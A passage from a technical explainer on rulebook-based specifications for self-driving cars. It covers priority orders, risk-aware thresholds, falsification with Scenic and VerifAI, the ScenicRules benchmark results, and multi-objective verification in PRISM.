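- **Adding a rule at the bottom**, below every existing rule.

Their theorem states that if x is strictly better than y before one of these operations, it is strictly better afterwards. This holds for an added priority because wherever x scores worse on a rule, its better score on a higher rule outweighs the worse one, and the higher rule still ranks above the other after the priority is added.

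A new rule at the bottom matters only when two traces have identical scores on every existing rule. It can't reverse a strict preference, and it can't settle an incomparable pair such as A and B, because either trace would need a better score on a higher rule to be preferred.

Adding a rule anywhere else can change the ranking completely. Suppose a manufacturer adds "get past the stalled vehicle" at the top. A breaks this rule because it stops, while B and C satisfy it. The order becomes B, C, A, so passing 0.4 m from the other vehicle now ranks above braking. Even adding a rule without ranking it against the others can make two outcomes incomparable when one was previously preferred.

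Splitting a rule in two isn't on the list of safe operations because it can reverse which outcome is preferred, as one of Censi and colleagues' experiments shows. They set up a planner so that two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. The car couldn't brake hard enough to avoid both. With a single collision rule that scored the expected speed at impact, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. They then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding collisions that someone else caused. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving against the traffic, at a higher speed than in the first collision.

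The nuTonomy production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups. They wanted public debate and regulation to settle the priorities for safety and liability, and manufacturers to be free to choose the rest.

A rulebook can leave several solutions incomparable, and someone still has to choose one for the car to follow. Halder and colleagues count this as a drawback of rulebooks. At nuTonomy, developers resolved the open priorities until they had a total order, which the planner used. The car therefore follows one manufacturer's completion of the partial order in the shared specification.

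### An objective near the top silences the rules below it

Many traces can satisfy the same temporal-logic property in a rulebook. They all score zero on it, so the rules below it determine how they rank. But two traces almost never have exactly the same total jerk or path length. If an objective like that is ranked high in the order, it settles nearly every comparison, and the rules below it rarely affect the ranking.

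Clearance shows the problem because it can be either a property or an objective. Suppose the designers drop the 1 m requirement and score clearance as "the more the better", say as 10 m minus the smallest clearance, so lower is better. Now add a trace D, in which the car brakes hard and also veers 1.5 m out of its lane, ending with a clearance of 2.1 m and a total jerk of 40. A scores 8 on clearance and D scores 7.9. D therefore beats A because of 10 cm of unnecessary clearance, although A was already 2 m away and did better on both other rules by staying in its lane and giving a smoother ride.

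With the original requirement, A and D both score zero on clearance, and A wins on lane keeping. Censi and colleagues use a similar cut-off in their overtaking experiment, where the clearance score is max(0, C₀ − distance) and C₀ is the distance beyond which extra room no longer counts. For the same reason, a violation score built from robustness should be max(0, −ρ). Using −ρ alone would reward the car for exceeding every margin.

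Another solution is to rank raw objectives last, so that no rule below them is ignored. Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues did this in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013). Among trajectories that reach the goal, their planner finds the least unsafe ones, then picks the one with the lowest cost. This works for one objective, but if travel time and comfort both matter and time ranks higher, comfort will hardly ever affect the choice.

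Treating small differences as ties can bring back cycles. Suppose clearance ranks above jerk, and differences in clearance of less than 10 cm don't count. Trace E has a clearance of 2.00 m and a jerk of 30, F has 1.92 m and 20, and G has 1.84 m and 10. F beats E because their clearances differ by only 8 cm and F has less jerk. G beats F for the same reason. But E beats G because its clearance is 16 cm greater, which is enough to count. A fixed cut-off avoids the cycle because it scores each trace separately before any comparison.

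The cut-off helps only when some trace can meet it. If every available manoeuvre passes within 1 m of the stalled vehicle, one more centimetre of clearance again outweighs everything ranked below it.

### Scoring only the risk above a threshold

Uncertainty creates the same problem for properties. A planner has to choose a manoeuvre while other road users' behaviour is still uncertain, and nearly every manoeuvre carries some chance of a collision. If the planner scores the collision rule by its expected violation, almost no manoeuvre scores exactly zero. A manoeuvre with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash would then rank above one with a two-in-a-billion chance of the same crash, regardless of the effects on lane-keeping, traffic or passengers.

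Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, and the rule's new score is

max(risk − threshold, 0).

All manoeuvres whose risk is at or below the threshold tie at zero, so lower rules can choose between them. Each rule can use a different measure. She discusses four:

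- The expected value is the average violation.
- The worst case is the largest violation that might happen.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the violation stays at or below with probability at least α. At 99%, it ignores how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is, roughly, the average violation over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. At 99%, it averages the worst 1%.

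Her model also allows other road users to react to the car. In her main example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. With probability 0.98, they all stay there. With probability 0.001, someone steps out whatever the car does. With probability 0.009, someone takes any slowing as an invitation and steps out, and with probability 0.01, someone steps out only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

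The car can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake at 4.5 m/s² and stop just in time, or keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane. The top rule is to avoid collisions, scored by the square of the impact speed. Next is lane keeping, followed by two rules that are not ranked against each other, one for not holding up traffic and one for comfort. The probabilities and scores come from a worked example, not from measurements of pedestrians.

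| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Lane | Traffic | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move aside | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has the highest expected collision score, even though it seems cautious. Compared with keeping speed, it reduces the score of a collision from 225 to 175 but makes a collision ten times as likely, so the expected score rises from 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 to 0.010 × 175 = 1.75. A model that treated the pedestrians as unaffected by the car would rank these two options in the opposite order.

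Other measures reverse the order of these two manoeuvres:

| Measure of collision risk | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| VaR, 99.5% | 0 | 175 |
| VaR, 99.95% | 225 | 175 |
| CVaR, 99% | 22.5 | 175 |
| CVaR, 99.9% | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

Braking to a stop and moving aside have no collision risk on any measure. VaR at 99.5% gives keeping speed a risk of zero because a collision happens in only 0.1% of cases, outside the 99.5% that the measure covers. CVaR at 99% counts that collision but averages it with the harmless outcomes in the rest of the worst 1%. As the level rises, the average includes fewer harmless outcomes, and above about 99.87% keeping speed becomes the riskier of the two.

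The choice then depends on both the measure and the thresholds. The next table applies her definitions to several settings, with thresholds of zero for traffic and comfort.

| Collision measure and threshold | Choice with a lane threshold of 0 | Choice with a lane threshold of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 0.20 | Brake to a stop | Move aside |
| Expected value, 0.25 | Keep speed | Keep speed or move aside |
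| VaR 99.5%, 0 | Keep speed | Keep speed or move aside |
| VaR 99.95%, 0 | Brake to a stop | Move aside |
| CVaR 99.9%, 200 | Slow gently | Move aside |
| Worst case, 200 | Slow gently | Move aside |

Raising the expected-value threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 changes the car's behaviour from an emergency stop to not slowing at all. A designer who chooses the higher threshold accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone at 15 m/s in return for a normal drive. Ranking the rules was meant to stop designers from trading safety against convenience, but setting the threshold lets them do it again. They do now have to write the trade-off down as a single number that other people can question.

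Slowing gently is hard to justify in this framework. It ranks first only if its collision risk is within the collision threshold, the risk of keeping speed exceeds that threshold, and the lane threshold is below 1 m. With the worst-case measure, the collision threshold must be at least 175 and below 225. The designer would then accept an impact at 13.2 m/s but not one at 15 m/s, which few people would want to defend in public. Wongpiromsarn also lists CVaR above about 99.87% as a setting that favours slowing gently, but this too needs a suitable threshold, because braking to a stop ranks first when the threshold is zero. Under the expected value, slowing gently never ranks first, because any threshold that allows it also allows keeping speed, which holds up traffic less.

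The four rules also leave out other vehicles. Braking to a stop might cause a rear-end collision, and moving aside might put the car in front of oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn notes that an incident in Romania prompted the example. A Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

### What follows for safe and optimal manoeuvres

A risk-aware rulebook gives each manoeuvre one score per rule, so it is still a rulebook, and the proof that rules out cycles still applies. Wongpiromsarn defines a manoeuvre as safe if it is within the threshold on every rule, and as optimal if no other manoeuvre is strictly better. She proves that every safe manoeuvre is optimal, and that if any safe manoeuvre exists, no unsafe one is optimal.

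"Safe" here covers comfort and travel time as well as collisions. If the threshold for jerk is zero, a car is safe only if it has no jerk, so none of the traces A, B and C would be safe, although A is optimal when c is above l and l is above j. If the threshold is generous, several manoeuvres may be safe, and the rulebook then ranks them equally, even if one is much smoother. A designer who wants the car to keep improving an objective has to set that objective's threshold at a level the car can't reach, and the theorem about safe manoeuvres is then of little use.

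Another result is that if an alternative does better than the optimal manoeuvre on one rule, the optimal manoeuvre must do better, in at least some possible situations, on another rule that isn't lower in priority. Engineers can use this to explain the car's choice. For instance, if the car slows gently under the worst-case setting, they can justify the delay to traffic by pointing out that the car would be moving more slowly on impact if someone stepped out anyway.

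Wongpiromsarn extends this to single situations, such as "in this case, the other manoeuvre would have been better". The extension requires a risk measure that rises whenever the violation gets worse in some situations with positive probability and better in none. Of her four measures (expected value, VaR, CVaR and the worst case), only the expected value always meets this condition. CVaR at 99%, for example, stays the same if a mild violation outside the worst 1% becomes slightly worse. People will often ask about a single situation after a real accident, but the extension may not apply to the measures that concentrate on rare disasters.

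### Finding the best manoeuvre

So far the rulebook has been used to compare manoeuvres supplied to it. Wongpiromsarn expects it to be especially useful when several planners each propose a few candidates. Synthesis is harder because the algorithm has to find the best behaviour itself.

The main earlier work is *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, which Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. In the university's account, Wongpiromsarn says that their algorithms plan efficiently with complex priorities and outperform standard methods in situations where those methods fail. According to her risk-aware paper, the algorithms also work for risk-aware rulebooks, but only for expected values and for rules whose scores add up along the route.

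It matters that scores add up because the algorithms build long routes from short pieces. Time spent outside the lane suits them, since a route's total is the sum of the totals for its pieces. Smallest clearance doesn't add up this way because it is a minimum, and neither does ordinary STL robustness. The excess over a threshold doesn't add up either. If the threshold is 5 and each half of a route scores 4, neither half exceeds it, but the whole route exceeds it by 3. An algorithm would have to track the running total as well as the excess.

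Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, which appeared in September, drops both restrictions. The method needs only a simulator that returns the risk of any policy on each rule, and a known limit on how fast that risk can change as the policy's settings change. It first completes the rulebook into a total order, then works down from the top rule:

1. It divides the space of policies into boxes and evaluates the policy at the centre of each. If the risk at the centre is 5, the risk changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the whole box lies within 1 unit of the centre, then every policy in the box has a risk between 3 and 7.
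2. It discards boxes that can't contain a policy as good as the best one found so far, and splits the widest of the boxes it still needs to examine.
3. If some policy meets the rule's threshold, the method keeps all the policies that might meet it and moves to the next rule. Otherwise it looks for the smallest excess.

When time runs out, the method returns a policy. For each rule, it also returns a bound on how much better the best policy still under consideration at that level could be. The proof shows that these bounds hold however early the search stops.

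She tested it in a simulation of a car merging between two others on a motorway. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, covered collisions, forcing the car behind to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The first three used CVaR. The starting policy already met the collision threshold, so the search moved on almost at once to the braking threshold, which it met within a millisecond. The search reached its final policy within 22 ms, less than the 50 ms allowed. These times exclude the simulator, which the search called about 370 times per run, so they don't yet show the whole process is fast enough for a moving car.

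The guarantee is also weaker in this test than in the theorem. Wongpiromsarn estimated how fast the risks can change by sampling pairs of policies and then added a safety factor. If the true rate is higher than the resulting bound, the search can discard a box that contains the best policy. She also merged the front and rear collision rules by taking the larger of the two scores, which doesn't meet Censi and colleagues' condition for merging. Scores of 3 and 1 merge to the same value as scores of 3 and 2, so the search could return a policy that is strictly worse under the original rules.

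The thresholds in this test matter as much as the algorithm. The gap rule requires three seconds but allows an average shortfall of two seconds over the worst cases. Once the car is fully in the new lane, a policy can therefore leave an average gap of about one second in those cases and still count as complying.

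## How are combined specifications tested in simulation?

VerifAI is an open-source Python toolkit that automates falsification, the search for simulated runs that break a specification. The specification can be a temporal-logic formula or a cost function. Engineers usually describe the traffic situations for these runs in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios that involve chance.

### From a scenario to a counterexample

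A Scenic program describes a family of situations. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a car drives straight across a four-way junction with another car nearby. The program leaves several numbers open: the speeds of the two cars, how hard the first car brakes (between half and full force) and how close an object must be for the first car to brake (10 to 20 m). Each choice of numbers gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

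ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* describes a falsification loop in which a sampler picks a value for each open parameter, the simulator runs the scenario with the system under test driving the car, and a monitor scores the trace on every rule. The sampler can then use the scores to pick the next values.

According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, the toolkit lists runs with negative robustness in an error table and runs with positive robustness in a safe table.

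Passive samplers draw values without using the feedback, either at random or from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the ranges evenly. Active samplers use the feedback to choose later values. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, for example, moves towards values that have already produced counterexamples. This finds more failures, but many of them are nearly identical. Because the sampler favours values that lead to failures, the share of runs that fail no longer estimates how often the car would fail in ordinary use.

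Simulation takes up most of the testing time, since a single run in a realistic simulator can last a minute or more. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and Verifai*, therefore ran five simulators at once. They searched each of seven scenarios for 30 minutes, basing the scenarios on a US road-safety agency's list of common pre-crash situations. The parallel version completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs. With the Halton sampler, they could also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a random scenario is unsafe, and the extra runs narrowed this interval to between 44% and 61% of its original width.

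### A sampler for several rules

Viswanadha and colleagues also wrote a sampler that balances finding more failures against finding different ones. They borrowed the idea from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, choosing between the machine that has paid best so far and those barely tried.

The sampler splits the range of each parameter into equal buckets and treats each bucket as a machine. With a single rule, a counterexample is a payout, and each bucket gets the score

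(share of its runs that were counterexamples) + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of runs so far and n is the number that used this bucket. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest score. Suppose that after 50 runs one bucket has produced 12 counterexamples in 30 runs, and another has produced none in 4. The first scores 0.4 + 0.51 = 0.91 and the second scores 0 + 1.40 = 1.40, so the sampler tries the neglected bucket next.

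When a specification has several rules, the sampler has to select which kinds of failure to look for again. It records which rules each run broke and uses the rulebook to compare that combination with earlier ones. It keeps a combination only if it has found none worse, so it can keep two that the rulebook doesn't rank against each other. A bucket gets credit for each of its runs that produced a combination the sampler still keeps. When a run produces a worse combination, the sampler deletes those the rulebook ranks as less serious, along with their credit.

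The sampler chooses a bucket for each parameter separately, which can hide a danger that depends on two parameters together. Suppose two cars collide at a junction only if they arrive at the same moment, which happens when both are fast or both are slow. Fast and slow then look equally dangerous for each car considered separately, and the sampler cannot record that the speeds need to match. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest, as future work, looking for parameters that the sampler should choose jointly.

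The sampler was tested on a junction with five other vehicles and five rules, each requiring the car to stay at least 5 m from one of the vehicles. The aim was to break as many rules as possible in the same run.

| Specification | Sampler | Rules broken, one simulator | Rules broken, parallel simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules in a total order | Bandit | 4 | 5 |
| Five rules in a partial order | Bandit | 4 | 5 |
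| Five rules with no priorities | Bandit | 3 | 4 |
| One combined rule, broken only if all five fail | Cross-entropy | No counterexample found | |

Priorities probably help because they shorten the list of failures that the sampler tries to repeat. The list always has one entry under a total order, but five unranked rules can put up to ten combinations on it (every pair of rules, for instance), and the sampler divides its effort among them. The evidence is thin, though. The gain is one rule in each case, and Viswanadha and colleagues report a single result per setting, so luck could account for it.

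The combined rule failed completely, possibly because a run that breaks four of the five rules still counts as safe, so the search isn't rewarded for coming close. But that test also used a different sampler, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from combining the rules. A fair comparison would have run the bandit sampler on the combined rule too.

### Rules and priorities that change during a run

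A rulebook normally applies to the whole of a run. In 2024, Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, pointed out that priorities may need to change as a run goes on. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under the control of software.)

One of their scenarios is close to the stalled-vehicle example. A car approaches an obstruction in its lane and can get past only by crossing the centreline. While the obstruction is far away, the rule to stay in lane ranks above the rule to keep clear of the obstruction, so that the car doesn't cross the centreline too early. Once the car is within a set distance, the ranking of the two rules is reversed. After the car has passed, the clearance rule no longer applies.

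A dynamic rulebook consists of rules, their priorities, and an update function that takes the current rulebook and state and returns a new rulebook. A run therefore divides into segments, each with its own fixed rulebook, and the monitor scores each segment separately. In the basic version, each segment also has its own sampler.

In some scenarios the segments aren't known in advance. For example, a junction manager that lets vehicles through in order of arrival needs additional rules whenever a vehicle joins the queue and fewer when one leaves. In such scenarios, the rulebook is built during each run, and one sampler is used for all the segments.

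A fixed rulebook can often express the same priorities if the designer splits a rule in two. "Stay in lane while the obstruction is far away" could rank above clearance, and "stay in lane while it is near" could rank below it. Chang and colleagues describe a household robot that must keep away from a person while it fetches a box, then approach the same person to deliver it. They write that no single fixed rulebook can hold both rules. This is true if each rule covers the whole run, but an ordinary temporal-logic formula can limit the first rule to part of the run: "keep away from the person until you have the box". A clearer advantage of segments is that they can reveal a small failure near the start of a run. A fixed rulebook compares whole runs, so a more serious failure later in the run can hide the earlier one.

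### Adding up the broken rules

Chang and colleagues also changed the sampler, because the bandit version discards too much information. Suppose it finds a run that breaks the four lower-priority rules out of five, and then finds one that breaks only the top rule. The second combination is worse, so the sampler deletes all its information about breaking the other four. That information would have helped it find a run that breaks all five.

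Their replacement gives each run an error value, which is the sum of the weights of the rules the run breaks. A rule's weight is 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. In one of their examples, rule r₄ ranks highest, r₃ and r₂ share the next rank, and r₁ ranks lowest. Three rules rank below r₄, so its weight is 8. Only r₁ ranks below r₃ and r₂, so they weigh 2 each, and r₁ weighs 1. A run that breaks r₄, r₂ and r₁ has an error value of 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. The four weights add up to 13, so the normalised error value is 11/13, or about 0.85.

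The new sampler scores each bucket by the average normalised error value of its runs, plus a bonus for buckets it has rarely tried. In the case with five rules, the two runs have error values of 15 and 16, and the sampler learns from both.

The experiments used 900 simulations for each segment of the driving scenarios and 600 for each segment of the robot scenario. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke at least one rule. The "fixed rulebook" column shows results for the new sampler with all segments' rules merged into one rulebook.

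| Segment | Fixed rulebook, new sampler | Dynamic rulebook, new sampler | Dynamic rulebook, bandit | Dynamic rulebook, Halton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction: far away | 5.7 | 31.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| Obstruction: near | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Obstruction: passed | 35.7 | 57.1 | 75.3 | 29.9 |
| Lane change: before | 57.8 | 73.9 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| Lane change: after | 42.6 | 51.4 | 44.8 | 33.3 |
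| Junction: approaching | 98.3 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Junction: crossing | 96.3 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Junction: leaving | 62.0 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 57.0 |
| Robot: fetching the box | – | 86.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Robot: delivering it | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The dynamic rulebook helps most when the car is far from the obstruction, where it raises the share from 5.7% to 31.3%. It makes almost no difference at the junction. Some advantage is expected, because concentrating on one segment is easier for a sampler than looking for failures anywhere in the run.

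The new sampler usually beats the bandit sampler, but not after the car has passed the obstruction or while the robot fetches the box. In the robot's case, even the Halton sequence, which uses no feedback, found more failures than the new sampler. Chang and colleagues write that their framework finds more counterexamples, and more significant ones. The averages mostly support this, but within each segment every method reached the same maximum error value, so the new methods found bad failures more often but found none that were worse by this measure.

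The one-sampler version also worked on the junction manager. Every run broke a rule, and the worst had a normalised error value of 0.959. On the lane change, where both versions could run, separate samplers found more failures than one sampler did, with 73.9% against 64.1% before the change and 51.4% against 36.6% after it.

### Does the error value respect the rulebook?

Chang and colleagues state as a proposition that if one run violates the rulebook more than another, it has the higher error value.

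This is true if a run can only keep or break each rule. A rule with k rules below it weighs 2ᵏ. The lowest of those k rules has nothing below it and weighs 1, the next has at most one rule below it and weighs at most 2, and so on. Together they weigh at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1, so breaking a rule adds more to the total than breaking every rule below it. If run x is strictly worse than run y, every rule that only y breaks is below some rule that only x breaks, so x has the higher total.

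However, their definition of a worse run takes into account how badly each run breaks each rule, while the error value depends only on which rules are broken. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above a limit of 20 on total jerk, so that the weights are 4, 2 and 1. In trace C, the car drives on and passes 0.6 m too close to the stalled vehicle but breaks no other rule, so the error value is 4. In trace H, the car passes only 0.1 m too close but also leaves its lane, so the error value is 6. Under the rulebook, C is worse because it breaks the top rule by more. The proposition fails because H has the higher error value.

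Chang and colleagues' own experiment shows the effect on a search. After the lane change, the new sampler broke a rule in 51.4% of runs and the bandit sampler in 44.8%. But the bandit's runs came closer to the other vehicles. Averaged over all runs, they fell short of the safe distance by 2.68 for the first vehicle and 1.38 for the second, compared with 2.44 and 0.91 for the new sampler. Chang and colleagues call this a similar degree of violation, which is fair for the first vehicle but less so for the second.

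The error value also ranks runs that the rulebook leaves incomparable. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, and the jerk limit is not ranked against either. Clearance then weighs 2 and the other two rules weigh 1 each. C breaks clearance and scores 2, while A, which brakes hard, breaks the jerk limit and scores 1. The search treats C as the worse failure, although the designers never decided that. The weights also depend on how finely the designers divide the rules. If they split lane keeping into one rule for each side of the lane, the weight of clearance rises from 2 to 4, while the jerk limit stays at 1.

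These faults matter less in a search than they would in a planner. Rough guidance is enough to choose where to sample next, and engineers can compare the recorded runs properly afterwards with the ScenicRules software's comparison function.

Adding digits to the error value can partly fix this problem when the rules are in a total order. The error value is then a binary number with one digit per rule. With several digits per rule, as in the similar number that Halder and colleagues' planner minimises, the sampler could distinguish a slight violation from a severe one.

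### Nineteen driving rules in both forms

The two papers above mostly use short rulebooks of distance rules, lane rules and goals, all written as formulas. ScenicRules, published in February 2026, has 19 rules and mixes formulas with objective functions. Chang and colleagues describe it as the most extensive collection of formalised driving rules so far.

Fourteen of the rules are STL formulas with a violation score. The other five, which cover lane keeping, lane centring and three aspects of comfort, are objective functions. The table shows how the scores work.

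| Rule | Form | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Always | Kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains |
| No collision with a vehicle | Always | Kinetic energy that both vehicles lose |
| Stay in the drivable area | Always | Largest value of: area of the car outside, plus squared distance from the drivable area |
| Stay on the correct side of the road | Always | Area of the car on the wrong side, summed over time |
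| Keep clear of other vehicles | Always | Largest shortfall in distance |
| Obey the speed limit | Always | Square of the largest excess |
| Reach the target region | Eventually | Smallest value of: area of the car outside, plus squared distance from the target |
| Lane keeping | Objective | Number of time steps outside the lane |
| Lane centring | Objective | Distance from the centreline, summed over time |
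| Comfort (three rules) | Objective | Jerk, forward acceleration and sideways acceleration, each summed over time |

Few of these scores are plain robustness values. The collision scores use energy because overlapping outlines don't show how hard the vehicles hit each other.

For the drivable area, Chang and colleagues started with robustness, defined as the area of the car outside the boundary. This area grows as the car crosses the edge but stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so a car just beyond the kerb scores the same as one 50 m into a field. They therefore added the square of the distance between the car and the drivable area. With this addition, a car with a 9 m² footprint scores 4.5 when half of it is outside, 9 when all of it is just outside, 13 at a distance of 2 m and 109 at 10 m.

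Such refinements affect which of two traces the rulebook prefers, but they have less effect on the search because both versions of the bandit sampler use only whether a run broke each rule. A car that ends up 10 m off the road gives the sampler the same feedback as one with a wheel over the edge.

### Grouping the rules

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to arrange 19 rules in a partial order, and few people could explain why they chose one over another. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, precautionary measures, social interpretability (driving in a way that others can predict), progress, and passenger comfort. Designers rank the groups, and every rule in a higher group takes priority over every rule in a lower one. Each group is itself a small rulebook, in which the rules may have equal rank or those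 about pedestrians and cyclists may come first.

Seven groups still have 5,040 possible total orders, but designers can discuss an order of seven items and adjust it for a particular setting. For an ambulance on duty, they might rank progress above road compliance so that the ambulance can drive against the traffic. For a car with weak brakes, they could move precautionary and safety-enhancing rules up.

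The rules in a group move together, so a change can allow more than the designer intended. The ambulance may now break any road-compliance rule to make progress, not only the rule about the correct side of the road. To allow only that exception, the designer would have to take the rule out of its group.

### What the benchmark found

ScenicRules has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios. Chang and colleagues wrote a generator for the common scenarios that combines manoeuvres and positions for the car and the road users around it. It can produce over a million combinations with three other road users. They restricted it to two other vehicles, with or without a pedestrian, and selected 100 scenarios with a pedestrian and 100 without by repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. Every scenario they left out differs from a selected one in at most two attributes,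 such as where a vehicle starts or whether it turns left.

The near-accident scenarios come from collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, turned a summary of each report into a Scenic program, and most programs needed only small manual corrections.

Two drivers were tested in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. One is a rule-based controller that follows a given path, and the other is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. A bandit sampler chose 30 sets of parameters for each scenario. At about 20 seconds per run, the 6,810 runs for each driver would take roughly 38 hours if run one after another.

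| Scenarios | Driver | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value | Rules broken at least once | Different combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 92.9% | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 | 100% | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 94.7% | 291 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 | 100% | 350 |
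| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 92.9% | 144 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100% | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 94.7% | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 | 100% | 40 |

Both drivers do badly in the first percentage column, where even one uncomfortable manoeuvre counts as breaking a rule. The normalised error values are more informative. In near-accident scenarios with only vehicles, the two drivers broke a rule almost equally often, but the PPO driver's average error value was about half that of the rule-based driver, so its violations were fewer or lower in priority. These values can safely be compared only between drivers facing the same rulebook, because they depend on how many rules there are and how they rank.

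The search found many kinds of failure, as the number of combinations shows. In one run of a scenario where the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left, the car failed to give way and hit the other vehicle. In another run, it swerved and avoided the collision, but left its lane and the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. These two runs, both from a single Scenic program, again present the choice between C and B.

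Thirty runs per scenario is a small number. The example configuration in the documentation has four open parameters with five buckets each, which gives 625 combinations, and 30 runs can reach fewer than 5% of them. The published results also don't include a comparison with a passive sampler, so they don't show how much the feedback helped.

### When does an objective count as violated?

The percentages depend on the threshold at which an objective function counts as violated. For lane keeping, the obvious threshold is zero steps outside the lane, which a car can achieve. Total jerk has no obvious threshold, because it is positive for any car that changes its acceleration.

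According to the ScenicRules documentation, users write each rule as a function that returns a positive score at any step where the car breaks the rule and zero otherwise. The software then takes the largest score or the sum. The documentation gives example thresholds, including a speed limit of 20 and a minimum clearance of 2 m, but none for lane centring or comfort.

Jerk probably counts as a violation only above some threshold. If any jerk counted, almost every run would be a counterexample, yet the rule-based driver completed 23.4% of its common vehicle-only runs without breaking a rule. The software also seems to include the objectives in the count. Without the five rules about pedestrians and cyclists, 14 of the 19 rules remain, including all five objectives. The 92.9% in the table matches 13 rules out of 14, and the 94.7% matches 18 out of 19.

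The headline percentages therefore depend on numbers that a reader of the paper and the documentation can't check. A stricter jerk limit would raise the share of failing runs even if neither driver's behaviour changed. The target-region rule, which is optional in the software, can also raise that share. The example configuration turns the rule on and stops each run after 180 steps, so a car that drives safely but slowly can fail by running out of time.

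### Failures that no driver could avoid

A counterexample to a single rule usually points to something an engineer should fix, but when rules conflict, it may only mean that no run could have satisfied them all. This is most likely in the near-accident scenarios, and a rate of 99.3% doesn't distinguish poor driving from unavoidable violations. A better test would compare each run with the best possible run from the same starting conditions.

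The obstruction scenario in the 2024 experiments allows a rough version of this test. Near the obstruction, every run broke a rule, because the car had to cross the centreline to get past. With the new sampler, 58.8% of runs broke both the lane-keeping and clearance rules. Clearance has a weight of 2 there and lane keeping has a weight of 1, so the average normalised error value of 0.725 implies that the other 41.2% crossed the centreline but kept a safe distance, which is the best result the scenario allows. By that standard, the car failed only in the 58.8% of sampler-chosen runs that broke both rules.

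## What can be proved about a property and an objective together?

Engineers with a complete model of a system and its surroundings can calculate the best result any policy could achieve, instead of searching for failures one run at a time. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP) whose probabilities are all known. The calculation covers every run of the model, including those a simulator would almost never produce.

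Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse without ever coming within 1 m of a person. It can take a safe route, which always satisfies this property and uses 10 units of energy, or a fast route, which satisfies it with probability 0.8 and uses 4. Its designers want to minimise expected energy use while satisfying the property with probability at least 0.9.

A robot that takes the same route on every trip has to take the safe one, at a cost of 10. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip satisfies the property with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

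No policy with a probability of at least 0.9 can have a cost below 7. The cost minus 30 times the probability is 10 − 30 × 1 = −20 on the safe route and 4 − 30 × 0.8 = −20 on the fast route. It is therefore −20 for every mixture of the two, so a mixture with a probability of at least 0.9 has a cost of at least 30 × 0.9 − 20 = 7.

PRISM, an open-source tool for checking probabilistic models, accepts the designers' question in this form:

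`multi(R{"energy"}min=? [ C ], P>=0.9 [ G clear ])`

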